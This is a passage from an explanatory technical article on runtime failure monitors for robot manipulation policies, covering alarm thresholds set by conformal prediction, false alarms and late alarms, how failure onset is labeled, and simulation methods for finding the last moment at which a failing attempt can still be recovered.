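# Detection delay and false alarms in runtime failure prediction for robot policies

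## How a failure monitor raises an alarm, and how it errs

Many robots that handle objects now run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's state and often a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually train such a policy by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce what they did. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a model already trained on images and text, so that one network can take instructions for many tasks.

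These policies work much less well in unfamiliar situations. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, reports success rates as high as 80–90% on tasks from training and 30–60% on new ones. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), lists changed lighting, an object of a different shape and a reworded instruction among the things that can make a VLA fail. Agia does not expect more training data to remove the problem, because a robot in everyday surroundings will eventually meet a situation that its policy handles badly.

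A runtime failure monitor is a separate program that runs while the robot acts and raises an alarm when the attempt seems likely to fail, based only on what has happened so far. The robot can then stop, or a person can take over. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, define the monitor's job as classifying, at every step, whether the policy will fail if it continues for the remaining time.

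### One rollout, step by step

One real-robot task in *SAFE* is to pick up a lid and place it on a pot. A rollout is a single attempt, from the start until success, failure or timeout, and a rollout of this task can last up to 400 time steps.

At the first step, the policy receives the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, and outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot usually executes only the first part of the chunk, then calls the policy again with fresh images. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that two common VLAs, π0 from the company Physical Intelligence and its variant π0-FAST, output 50 and 10 actions per call respectively, and that with either one the robot executes five actions before the next call. A 400-step rollout therefore contains 80 policy calls.

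At each call, the monitor computes a failure score, a number that is higher when failure seems more likely but need not be a probability. The robot continues its task as long as the score stays below a threshold. The first step at which the score crosses the threshold is the alarm time, which papers often call "detection time". In *SAFE*, the robot then aborts the task or a human takes control.

A score that is slow to compute also delays every alarm. The small network in *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond per call. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a score requiring 256 sampled action sequences took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own took about 0.04 seconds.

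### Where the score comes from

Most monitors use one of three signals. *SAFE* uses the policy's internal features: a small network, trained on earlier rollouts labeled only as successes or failures, computes a score from the activations in the VLA's last layer. Agia and colleagues use disagreement among sampled actions. They sample a batch of action chunks at each call and measure how much it differs from the previous batch over the time steps that both cover. Xu and colleagues look for unfamiliar observations. They model what the robot sees in successful demonstrations, and their score rises when the current view is unlikely under that model.

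When a policy is consistently wrong, its sampled actions agree, so a monitor that looks for disagreement can miss the failure. On a simulated task in which the policy confidently put a cover in the wrong place, the disagreement score of Agia and colleagues caught 12% of failures. They paired it with a vision-language model that judges progress from video but is far slower (GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond). A monitor that looks for unfamiliar observations can raise false alarms, because a policy may cope well with a scene it has never met. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions are also highly uncertain.

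### False alarms, missed failures and late alarms

A monitor can err by raising an alarm in a rollout that would have succeeded, raising no alarm in a rollout that fails, or raising an alarm in a failing rollout too late for intervention to help.

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm at any step, so a single threshold crossing in 80 calls makes a successful rollout count as a false alarm. Counting false alarms also requires knowing how the attempt would have ended, which no one can observe if the alarm stops the robot. Researchers therefore let test rollouts run to the end and work out afterwards when the alarms would have occurred.

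Late alarms are easy to overlook because the usual scoring counts them as successful detections. Agia and colleagues count a failure as detected if the warning comes at any step of the failed rollout, even in the last second, and report the average alarm time separately. This matters because, in nearly all of Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, the disagreement score flagged failures only after an average successful rollout would have finished.

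To separate late alarms from useful ones, people have to label when the failure began. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines failure onset as the first moment at which the mistake is apparent or a human operator would choose to take over. Warning time is failure onset minus alarm time, so it is positive when the alarm comes first. The early detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm comes at or before onset.

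An invented example shows how changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose the lid rollout lasts only ten policy calls and the lid slips out of the gripper at call 7, the failure onset. The failure scores at the ten calls are 0.11, 0.14, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.58, 0.66, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.94. Ten other rollouts of the same task succeed, and the highest score in each is 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.38, 0.46, 0.57 and 0.72.

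| Threshold | Alarm in the failing rollout | Warning time (calls) | False alarms in ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | none | 0 |
| 0.80 | call 8 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | call 6 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.30 | call 4 | +3 | 5 |

With a threshold of 0.95, the monitor misses the failure, and at 0.80 it raises the alarm one call after the lid has gone. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 gives one call of warning but interrupts two in ten successful rollouts, and at 0.30 the monitor interrupts half of them. No threshold gives a timely alarm here without any false alarms, because an alarm by call 7 needs a threshold under 0.66 and the score in one successful rollout peaked at 0.72. Only a score that better separates successful rollouts from failed ones could fix that.

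### Setting the threshold from successful rollouts

Most recent monitors set their alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of scores on known examples to bound an error rate without assuming any particular distribution. A threshold chosen by eye gives no such bound for future rollouts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) stresses that conformal prediction works with any score from any model, however crude.

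A robot failure monitor has many chances to err in each rollout. If every call had a 1% chance of a false crossing, and the calls were independent, about 55% of successful 80-call rollouts would contain at least one. Calls within a rollout are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a low error rate per call does not ensure a low error rate per rollout.

The simplest remedy is to reduce each rollout to one number, its maximum score. With a constant threshold, a rollout contains an alarm somewhere exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold. The procedure is then short:

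1. Collect n successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor. They form the calibration set.
2. Run the monitor over each one and record its maximum score.
3. Choose α, the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful rollout, and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest of the n maxima, and raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds it.

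Römer and colleagues describe a constant threshold of this kind, taken from the maximum scores of their calibration rollouts. Agia and colleagues use nearly the same threshold, but take it from the scores at the end of each rollout. Their score is a running sum of non-negative terms, so its final value is also its maximum.

With 19 successful rollouts and α = 0.10, k is 20 × 0.90 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 maxima, or the second largest. If nothing distinguishes a twentieth successful rollout from these 19, its maximum is equally likely to land at any of the 20 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only at rank 19 or 20, so the chance of exceeding it is 2 in 20, or 10% (ties can only lower it).

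The argument assumes that nothing distinguishes the new rollout from those in the calibration set, or in technical terms, that the rollouts are exchangeable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. The order of the rollouts then carries no information, so the new one could have swapped places with any in the calibration set. Independent rollouts of the same policy are exchangeable if their conditions are drawn the same way each time.

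A calibration set can be too small to support the requested bound on false alarms. With nine rollouts and α = 0.05, k is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine maxima to choose from. The only threshold that guarantees the bound is infinite, and a monitor with that threshold never raises an alarm. If the threshold were the largest of the nine maxima, a tenth success would exceed it with probability 1 in 10, twice the requested rate. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) therefore calls a pair of n and α feasible only when k is no greater than n. A 5% bound needs at least 19 successful rollouts, and a 1% bound needs at least 99.

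Real-robot studies can have too few calibration rollouts for the conformal bound to hold at small α. Römer and colleagues calibrated on ten successful rollouts for each of their two physical tasks and averaged their results over ten levels of α, from 0.10 down to 0.01. With ten rollouts, the rank rule gives a finite threshold only at α = 0.10. Their results at the stricter levels are still useful measurements, but the conformal bound does not cover them.

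Normal scores often change during a task, so Xu and colleagues, *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* let the threshold vary with time. They use a band around the average score curve of successful rollouts, wide enough to cover whole rollouts at the chosen rate. Römer and colleagues also tried a simpler version with a separate quantile at each step, which lacks the whole-rollout guarantee. A later section describes how it behaves differently in practice.

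### What α bounds

α limits the chance that the monitor raises an alarm at any point in a new successful rollout that is exchangeable with the calibration set. Each part of that statement matters.

The chance is an average over calibration sets as well as new rollouts, as Agia and colleagues point out about their own guarantee. The false-alarm rate from any one set can therefore be higher or lower. In the example with 19 independent rollouts, the monitor's long-run false-alarm rate exceeds 20% whenever at most one of the 19 maxima falls in the top fifth of maxima for successful rollouts. This happens for about 8% of calibration sets. A team that calibrates once and deploys cannot tell from the procedure alone whether its set is one of them.

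Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail outside the laboratory. Xu and colleagues calibrated on ordinary conditions and then changed the scene, for instance by crumpling the towel the robot had to fold and adding an unfamiliar spatula. Most of their scores performed worse, and in some cases the monitor flagged nearly every successful attempt. The robot often completed the task, but slowly or with jerky movements, and the scores rose accordingly. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these attempts should perhaps count as failures. *SAFE* reports a milder version of the problem after calibrating on some tasks and testing on others. False-alarm rates stayed close to α on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

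α limits the share of successful attempts that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. If a policy succeeds in 95 attempts out of 100, a monitor working exactly at α = 0.10 interrupts nine or ten of those successes, so most of its alarms are false even if it catches all five failures.

α does not limit missed failures or late alarms, because the calibration set contains only successes and the procedure does not depend on how failures score. A random-noise score would satisfy the false-alarm bound as well as the best network, and would catch roughly one failure in ten by chance if failed and successful rollouts were equally long. Suppose the threshold in the worked example, the 18th smallest of the 19 maxima, is 0.70. In the invented lid rollout, the score first passes 0.70 at call 8, so a correctly calibrated monitor raises the alarm one call after the lid has slipped. A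 guarantee against that kind of error, which Podolinsky and colleagues set out to provide, needs failed rollouts in the calibration set, each labeled with the moment the failure began.

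## Marking when a robot's attempt begins to fail

A simulator can record whether a rollout succeeded, and on a real robot a person can usually tell from the final scene. It is harder to tell when a failed rollout began to fail. Someone has to mark that moment in the recording, by hand or with a model, and researchers use several rules for choosing it.

### Definitions in use

In *SAFE*, annotators watched videos of the failed rollouts and marked the time when they thought a person should step in to prevent the failure. This time is obvious for some failures, such as a broken object. It is less clear when a policy freezes, because it may start moving again, or when it keeps missing its grasp, because there is no single point of failure. In those cases, the annotators marked a time after the policy had been stuck for a few seconds or had retried the grasp a few times. If an attempt looked plausible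 throughout but ran out of time, they marked the end of the rollout.

In *FailureSpot*, the onset is the first moment when the robot clearly deviates from the task, such as by missing the target object, standing idle or moving randomly in free space. This rule makes no allowance for retries, so it tends to give an earlier onset than the takeover rule. If the robot recovers and completes the task, the annotators also mark a recovery time.

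Podolinsky and colleagues, who built a monitor called VLA-TuG, mark the onset of failure by applying their criteria in a fixed order. They first use the earliest point at which the mistake that caused the failure is apparent. If there is no single mistake but a person would take over, as when the robot is stuck, they use the time when that would happen. If the attempt is plausible but too slow, they follow *SAFE* and use the end of the rollout.

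The word "responsible" matters when a rollout contains more than one mistake. Suppose a robot knocks over a cup, sets it upright, carries on normally and later drops the plate it was supposed to deliver. The first clear deviation is knocking over the cup, but the mistake responsible for the failure is dropping the plate. If a rollout ends in failure, the *FailureSpot* rule counts every step after the first deviation as failure, including the normal steps before the robot drops the plate.

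The fallback to takeover time affects a sizable share of the VLA-TuG labels. Rollouts in which the robot was stuck or made no progress were 14% of failures on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-X. On LIBERO-10, another simulated benchmark, they were about 25% for one policy and 30% for the other. Plausible but slow attempts were under 3% of failures in every dataset. This low share is helpful because when the onset is set at the end of the rollout, any alarm counts as early, even one in the last second. Many such failures in a dataset would raise every monitor's early detection rate.

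Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the *FailPoint-X* benchmark from one policy's failures in simulation. They excluded late successes when they could identify them, discarding 24 candidate failures for this reason.

Some definitions place the onset even earlier. *FailPatch* (2026) prompts a model to label the earliest visible wrong action or "commitment", so a robot reaching for the wrong cup could already be failing before it touches anything. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) places the onset slightly later, at the earliest observable moment when the robot's action causes a deviation that matters for the task.

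### A missed grasp, retried three times

An invented rollout shows how much these rules can differ. A robot has 30 seconds to pick up a mug. Its gripper closes but misses the mug at 6, 12, 18 and 24 seconds, and then time runs out. A monitor raises an alarm at 14 seconds.

| Rule | Failure onset | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover (*SAFE*) | 18 or 24 s | +4 or +10 s |
| First clear deviation (*FailureSpot*) | 6 s | −8 s |
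| Responsible mistake, with fallbacks (Podolinsky and colleagues) | 6 s, or the takeover time | −8 s, or +4 to +10 s |

The takeover time depends on whether "a few" retries means two or three. The VLA-TuG rule is also ambiguous, because annotators can disagree about which mistake was responsible for the failure. An annotator who blames the first miss will choose 6 seconds. Another may consider that miss harmless, since a retry could have worked, and blame the endless repetition instead. The list of failure types that Podolinsky and colleagues use allows both readings, with one category for failed grasps and another for robots that loop without progress. The end of the rollout is not a candidate for the start of the failure, because the misses are clearly visible.

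The best rule depends on what the alarm is for. If the alarm triggers a minor action, such as querying the policy again, it is sensible to mark failure at the first miss. If it summons a person, the takeover time makes more sense, because few operators would want to be called after every missed grasp. Early detection rates measured under different rules are not comparable.

### Attempts that go wrong and still succeed

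Suppose the last retry works, and the robot lifts the mug at 24 seconds and finishes in time. The annotators for *SAFE* would not label this rollout, although *SAFE* notes that successful rollouts can also show subtle signs of failure. VLA-TuG's onset labels likewise cover only failures. In *FailureSpot*, the rollout would get a deviation time of 6 seconds and a recovery time of 24 seconds. The steps between those times count as failure, even though the rollout counts as a success.

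The alarm at 14 seconds is a false alarm if alarms are scored by rollout and a correct detection if they are scored by step. Both descriptions are reasonable because the robot was in trouble at 14 seconds but did not need help.

Recovered successes in the calibration set can also raise the alarm threshold, because a good monitor should give high scores to a robot that is missing its grasps. A higher threshold can delay alarms in rollouts that do fail. Recovered successes could be removed before calibration with the labels from *FailPatch*. Under its prompt, the model marks a success as unreliable if it contains a failed grasp, a collision, a long stall or a retry. But a threshold calibrated only on clean successes bounds the false-alarm rate only for clean successes, so the rate across all successes could exceed α.

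### Labeling by hand and by model

For *FailureSpot*, people inspected 500 rollouts frame by frame for each of three policies. The method is meant to save labor in training, where it uses step-by-step labels for only 15% of the rollouts from three tasks, or about 22 rollouts per policy. Testing the monitor at each step still required labels for all 350 rollouts per policy from the other seven tasks.

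Li and colleagues had their annotator mark an interval instead of a single frame. The interval ran from the earliest frame at which the failure may have begun to the frame by which it had certainly happened. The target width was 10 to 40 frames, or half a second to two seconds, and the guideline was to widen the interval when unsure. If the robot was stuck, the annotator placed the interval near the start of the stall, whereas the *SAFE* annotators marked a failure only after a few seconds. Annotating 756 records took 5.4 hours, or about 26 seconds each.

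Marking the start of a failure as an interval rather than a single frame records the uncertainty about when it began. An evaluator could count an alarm before the interval as early and one after it as late, and report alarms within it separately.

Podolinsky and colleagues gave the job to a commercial model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which labeled the videos in three passes:

1. The model watches the whole video of a failed rollout and returns the type of failure and an approximate time.
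2. It watches a slowed-down clip around that time and narrows the onset to a single frame.
3. It describes the robot's action in a phrase of two to six words, such as "reaching for mug", for each three-second window. Successful rollouts get only this pass.

Labeling cost about one cent per failed rollout and under $50 in total, including queries the paper did not use. The released dataset has 3,180 simulated rollouts, including 1,537 failures with an onset. The monitor can't make use of single-frame precision on LIBERO-X, because it computes a score only once every 0.4 seconds there.

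A model will output an onset time whether or not the video supports one. *WorldGuide* (2026) prompts a Qwen model to give the onset to a tenth of a second and, when the time is mildly ambiguous, to give its most reasonable estimate instead of leaving the answer blank. *FailureGen* (2026) describes a more careful pipeline, in which several model workers propose events from overlapping stretches of video, separate passes review the proposals, and unresolved cases go to a person.

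### Do annotators agree?

There is very little evidence on how reliable these onset labels are. Neither *SAFE* nor *FailureSpot* reports how closely two people agree on when the same failure begins. Podolinsky and colleagues report no comparison between Gemini's onset times and human ones, so the accuracy of the labels behind their early detection rates is unknown. Li and colleagues say they could not estimate agreement because one person did all the annotation.

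Studies of related tasks give some indication of how consistently people can mark when a failure begins. In *RoboInF* (2026), one annotator marked the times of 24 contact events twice, at least a day apart, and the two sets of times differed by 0.052 seconds on average. So a person can mark the time of a sharp physical event consistently, but deciding whether that event started a failure is a different judgment. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) had three reviewers sort 30 failed attempts by cause. They were unanimous on 13 of the 15 manipulation failures, but they were agreeing on the kind of failure, not on when it began.

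The closest evidence comes from *RoboGaze* (2026), in which two annotators independently marked failures in 914 clips used to evaluate robot world models, which generate video of a robot acting. Their agreement on whether a failure occurred was 0.74 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Their overlap on when it occurred, measured as the time both marked divided by the time either marked, averaged 0.61 and fell to 0.50 for clips longer than 80 seconds. Two ten-second spans overlap by 0.61 when one starts about 2.4 seconds after the other. Generated video differs from recorded rollouts, so these numbers do not carry over directly, but they suggest that disagreements of a second or more about onset would be unsurprising.

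As a direct check, a second person could label 100 failures in about 45 minutes, working at the pace of Li and colleagues' annotator.

### Moving the onset by one or two seconds

Without agreement figures, the next best check is whether the results hold when the labels change. Podolinsky and colleagues moved the labeled onset of every failure later by one second, then by two, and rescored the same alarms without retraining anything. Their measure is the average early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so 100 would mean that the monitor detected every failure in time at every false-alarm rate in that range. The table gives some of their results, all on tasks that were not used to train the monitors. SAFE-LSTM is the recurrent-network version of *SAFE*, and STAC is the score based on disagreement among sampled actions.

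| Setting | Monitor | Original onset | 1 s later | 2 s later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-X, new skills | VLA-TuG | 39.0 | 40.5 | 41.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | SAFE-LSTM | 30.1 | 31.7 | 33.6 |
| LIBERO-10, policy π0.5 | VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 52.5 | 55.4 |
| LIBERO-10, policy π0.5 | STAC | 36.4 | 43.0 | 53.2 |
| Real robot | VLA-TuG | 25.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| Real robot | SAFE-LSTM | 25.1 | 26.8 | 28.9 |

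Marking the onset of failure later can only help a monitor's score, since some alarms that counted as late now count as early. Monitors that tend to raise the alarm late gain the most. STAC gained almost 17 points on LIBERO-10 and nearly closed the gap with VLA-TuG.

On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG kept its rank among the monitors. On the real robot, it started less than one point ahead of SAFE-LSTM and fell behind after a one-second shift. That small lead was unreliable because both monitors' results varied by more than ten points across data splits. The real-robot failures also happened quickly. More than half were failed grasps, which began at 4.7 seconds on average, so two seconds is a large part of the time available for a warning.

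Podolinsky and colleagues conclude that their LIBERO-X results do not depend on the exact failure time. Their test supports this for onsets up to two seconds later, but it does not cover earlier onsets or errors that vary between rollouts. It also provides little evidence about the effect of changing the definition, which moves the onset by 12 to 18 seconds in the mug example.

### Visible mistakes and the point of no return

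These definitions all depend on what an observer can see. The point of no return is the last moment at which a stated set of interventions can still rescue the attempt with a stated probability. It can come before or after the visible mistake.

A robot often makes its mistake before the task is beyond rescue. After the first missed grasp, the mug is still standing where it was. A robot that picks up the wrong object, the most common failure on LIBERO-X, can usually put it down again. To measure how often a person could still rescue the task, Li and colleagues restored the simulator to random frames inside each marked interval and had a human operator take over. The operator succeeded in 88.8% of attempts. A robot working against its original deadline would probably do worse, because the operator had up to 90 seconds per attempt and some of the frames may have preceded the actual mistake.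 Still, an alarm shortly after a visible mistake can leave time for a rescue, even though it counts as late.

In other cases the attempt is lost before anything looks wrong. A robot may grip a block too loosely, carry it for a while and then drop it out of reach. The loose grip causes the failure, but the drop is the obvious moment to mark. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted failed simulated rollouts from saved states to find the last state from which the policy still had at least an even chance of succeeding without help. Only 14 of 66 failures with one policy had such a state. Among those in which the robot later dropped an object, the state came a median of 34 steps before the drop. If an annotator marks the drop as the onset, an alarm 20 steps earlier counts as early, though by then the policy would typically no longer have had an even chance of recovering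 on its own.

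## Finding the last moment at which recovery is possible

To find the point of no return in a failed rollout, researchers have to work out what would have happened if the robot or a person had acted differently at each earlier moment. In control theory, the exact question is whether any action could still prevent the failure. That is usually too hard to answer for a learned manipulation policy, so researchers restart failed attempts in simulation and count how often a particular response rescues them.

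### States that no action can save

Suppose a cart is rolling toward a wall at 1 meter per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 meters per second each second. It needs 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 meters to stop, so its point of no return is 0.25 meters from the wall. If it is still moving at 1 meter per second when it is 0.20 meters away, it has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision.

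In control theory, a backward reachable set is the set of states that can lead to a chosen target. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The target contains every state in which they are too close, and the backward reachable set contains the states from which they could end up too close despite the best possible control. Strictly, this set covers arrival at the target exactly at the end of a fixed period, while a backward reachable tube covers arrival at any time during that period.

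In viability theory, recovery is possible until the system leaves the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines as the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. A system can leave the kernel well before it fails. In *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018), a model of a hopping robot can no longer avoid falling once the top of its hop drops below 0.675 on a normalized height scale, though it may manage a few more hops, each lower than the last.

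Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give an equation for the boundary. With W for the quantity it computes, the equation is:

W(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ W(f(s, a)) }

Here ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, which is negative once the robot has failed, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. W(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have, now or later, if it always takes the best action. For the cart, the margin is the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. At 0.20 meters, W is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. A negative W means failure is unavoidable, even if ℓ is still positive.

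In many manipulation failures, the robot stalls until time runs out without ever crossing a safety margin. The relevant concept for these failures is the reach-avoid set, which Bansal and colleagues define as the states from which a system can reach a target while respecting its constraints throughout. If the target is to finish the task by a deadline, the attempt can no longer succeed once the system leaves this set.

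### Why exact answers are out of reach for manipulation

Standard solvers divide the space of possible states into a grid, and the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still gives this as the reason the classical method works only for low-dimensional systems. At 100 grid values per variable, the cart's position and speed need 10,000 grid points. The joint positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm need 10²⁸, not counting the variables for any objects.

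Contact makes the problem harder because velocities can jump when a gripper touches something. *Computation of Regions of Attraction for Hybrid Limit Cycles Using Reachability* (Choi, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to such jumps and applied it to walking robots. *VBOC* (2023), which computes the viability boundary of a robot arm, cannot handle contact with a perfectly rigid surface. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a framework that covers both smooth motion and jumps, but calls the available tools for such systems limited.

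When a policy works from camera images, the exact state and friction coefficients are unavailable, and the failure itself may be hard to write as a formula. In one experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm picks up an open bag of Skittles. If it pulls the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the candy will spill whatever the robot does next, even though the spill is not yet visible. They trained a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed version of the camera view changes with the robot's actions, and a classifier that recognizes failures in that compressed form. They then learned to approximate W from the model's predictions, because even the compressed state (544 numbers in one experiment) was too large for an exact solution. Their safety controller cut violations by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy. Its safety assurance is limited by the data used to train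 the world model and the classifier.

Even an exact solution would only show when the best possible control could still recover. A deployed robot usually has only a few responses, such as stopping, backing off or calling a person, so an alarm has to come while at least one of them can still work.

### Restarting a failed rollout from saved states

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure this deadline by experiment. Their method, RESCUE, has five steps:

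1. Run the policy normally and save the full state of the simulator and the policy at every chunk boundary. Each saved state is a checkpoint.
2. Restore a checkpoint, apply one intervention and let the policy carry on until it succeeds or reaches the original time limit. Each restart is a branch.
3. Run several branches with different random seeds and count the successes.
4. Turn the count into a cautious estimate of the chance of success.
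5. Find the latest checkpoint at which the best available intervention meets a chosen criterion τ, such as 0.5.

In symbols, for a checkpoint sₜ at step t, an intervention a, a set of interventions A and B(t) remaining steps:

- Q(sₜ, a) = Pr(success within B(t) steps, given sₜ and a)
- V(sₜ) = max of Q(sₜ, a) over all a in A
- H = the largest t for which V(sₜ) ≥ τ

H is the recoverability horizon, and it is undefined if no checkpoint meets the criterion.

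The two interventions tested were "continue", in which the policy resumes, and "recover", in which the robot first follows a fixed script. The robot freezes for 8 steps, lowers and opens a closed gripper over 10 steps, then spends 12 steps retracting and settling. The script skips the lowering and opening if the gripper is already open. Both interventions use the original limit of 220 steps, so a branch from step 60 has 160 left, including the time the script takes. Small random changes to the arm's commands make the branches differ.

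A success rate from four branches is unreliable, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use a lower Jeffreys quantile instead. After k successes in K branches, they describe the unknown success probability by a Beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and K − k + ½. Their estimate is its 25% quantile, the value that the true probability exceeds with 75% probability under this distribution. At τ = 0.5, the rule works out as follows:

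| Successful branches | Raw success rate | 25% quantile | Recoverable at τ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | no |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.58 | yes |
| 9 of 16 | 0.56 | 0.48 | no |
| 10 of 16 | 0.63 | 0.54 | yes |

A checkpoint with two successes in four attempts has a raw success rate that exactly meets the criterion, but that result is too little evidence for the checkpoint to qualify, while three successes in four are enough.

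The number of branches matters because H is the latest checkpoint that meets the criterion, so one lucky result can place it too late. If the true chance of success is 0.3, at least three of four branches succeed about 8% of the time. Over ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one qualifies by luck is about 58%, if their results are independent. With 16 branches, the chance per checkpoint falls below 1%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore start with four branches and increase to 16 when a checkpoint is close to the criterion. When they reran 20 failures with 32 branches at every checkpoint, H changed in three of them under "continue" and in one under "recover".

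### How early the chance of recovery disappears

The main results come from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with altered versions of standard tasks. The earlier figure of 14 recoverable failures out of 66 is for the policy OpenVLA-OFT under "continue". The other 52 failures never met the criterion, even near the start. Looking for a point of no return in those rollouts makes little sense, since the altered task was probably beyond the policy from the beginning.

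In the 14 recoverable failures, the median horizon was step 44 of 220. It came a median of 7 steps after the first grasp attempt, in failures that included one, and a median of 34 steps before a drop, in failures where the robot dropped the object.

When the scripted recovery was also available, 34 of the 66 failures had a recoverable checkpoint, and the median horizon was step 64. Of the 13 failures that had a horizon under each intervention separately, "recover" gave a later horizon than "continue" in 11 and an earlier one in two. The median shift was 40 steps later.

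The script did not always help. With the policy π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable under either intervention, but the median horizon was step 90 for "continue" and step 70 for "recover". When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 of 51 at one noise level, and from 51 to 41 of 87 at a higher one. This is probably because the script takes time and releases a grasp that the policy might have used.

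The figure of 14 also depends on the random changes to the arm's commands. Without them, OpenVLA-OFT repeats the same actions and fails again. In the 61 failures that could be replayed this way, "continue" never succeeded. The 14 therefore measures how often small random changes let the policy recover. The scripted recovery did not need these changes, and 31 of the 61 failures still had a recoverable checkpoint without them.

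Alarms often came after the horizon. Under "continue", every monitor raised its alarm late in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. One simple monitor counts the chunk boundaries since the gripper last moved more than a centimeter. On OpenVLA-OFT's failures, it raised its alarm at step 133 on average, long after the typical horizon.

But an alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the horizon comes so early. On LIBERO-Plus, the timing of a monitor modeled on *SAFE* was no better than random. A monitor's share of late alarms therefore means little without the share for random alarms on the same rollouts. A later section discusses whether a timely alarm is worth the interruption.

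### Allowing for the time a repair takes

Recovery cannot begin until the robot responds to an alarm. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay between alarm and response in its deadline. Its simulated robot moves around a kitchen and executes chunks of 50 actions at ten actions per second. A monitor predicts how the robot's observations should change during each chunk and raises an alarm when they differ too much from the prediction. The policy then rewrites the rest of the chunk, which takes about three steps.

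To test the monitor, they pushed objects or the robot's base, shifted its joints or moved objects during a task. They define the irreversibility time as the earliest time after which none of their tested repairs can restore success. An alarm is timely if it comes no earlier than the onset of the disturbance and if

alarm time + repair delay < irreversibility time.

The effective lead is the time between the start of the new actions and the irreversibility time. In an illustration by Liu and colleagues, an object slips at step 15, the alarm comes at step 20 and the new actions begin at step 23. If the irreversibility time were step 36, the effective lead would be 13 steps, or 1.3 seconds.

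At a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, the monitor raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of the disturbed rollouts that would otherwise have failed, with a typical lead of 13.2 steps. Alarms before the onset count as errors here, although an early detection rate would count them as successes. Treating them as errors is reasonable for a sudden external push, which no monitor could have foreseen.

A slower response to the same alarm makes recovery less likely. When Liu and colleagues kept the alarms the same and varied only the delay, the success rate after a disturbance was 55.8% with an instant repair, 47.6% with a three-step delay and 31.4% with a ten-step delay. The recoverable share also fell with the size of the disturbance, from 90.4% after light disturbances to 42.1% after heavy ones, even though the monitor detected the heavy ones more reliably.

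The irreversibility time is a lenient deadline because its definition sets no minimum chance of success, so a rollout can still count as recoverable when a repair would work only occasionally. With the best repair rule, a single repair at the first alarm rescued only 16.9% of the rollouts that would otherwise have failed, although 77.9% of them had timely alarms. Allowing repeated alarms and repairs raised the overall success rate after a disturbance from 28.6% to 47.6%.

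### Testing an emergency stop on a real robot

*PREFAIL* (Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues, 2026) measured a deadline on a physical robot. An arm carries a box on a flat tray at full speed, and the attempt fails if the box falls off. The deadline, t_stop, is the latest step at which an emergency stop still keeps the box on the tray.

One method finds the last recoverable moment by binary search. It replays the same motion and stops the arm halfway to the moment the box fell. If the box doesn't fall this time, the deadline must be later, so the next replay stops three quarters of the way. If the box falls, the next replay stops earlier. Each replay halves the remaining interval, so 64 candidate steps take about six replays. RESCUE, by contrast, needs at least 224 branches for one OpenVLA-OFT failure, because it tests two interventions at each of 28 checkpoints and runs four branches per intervention.

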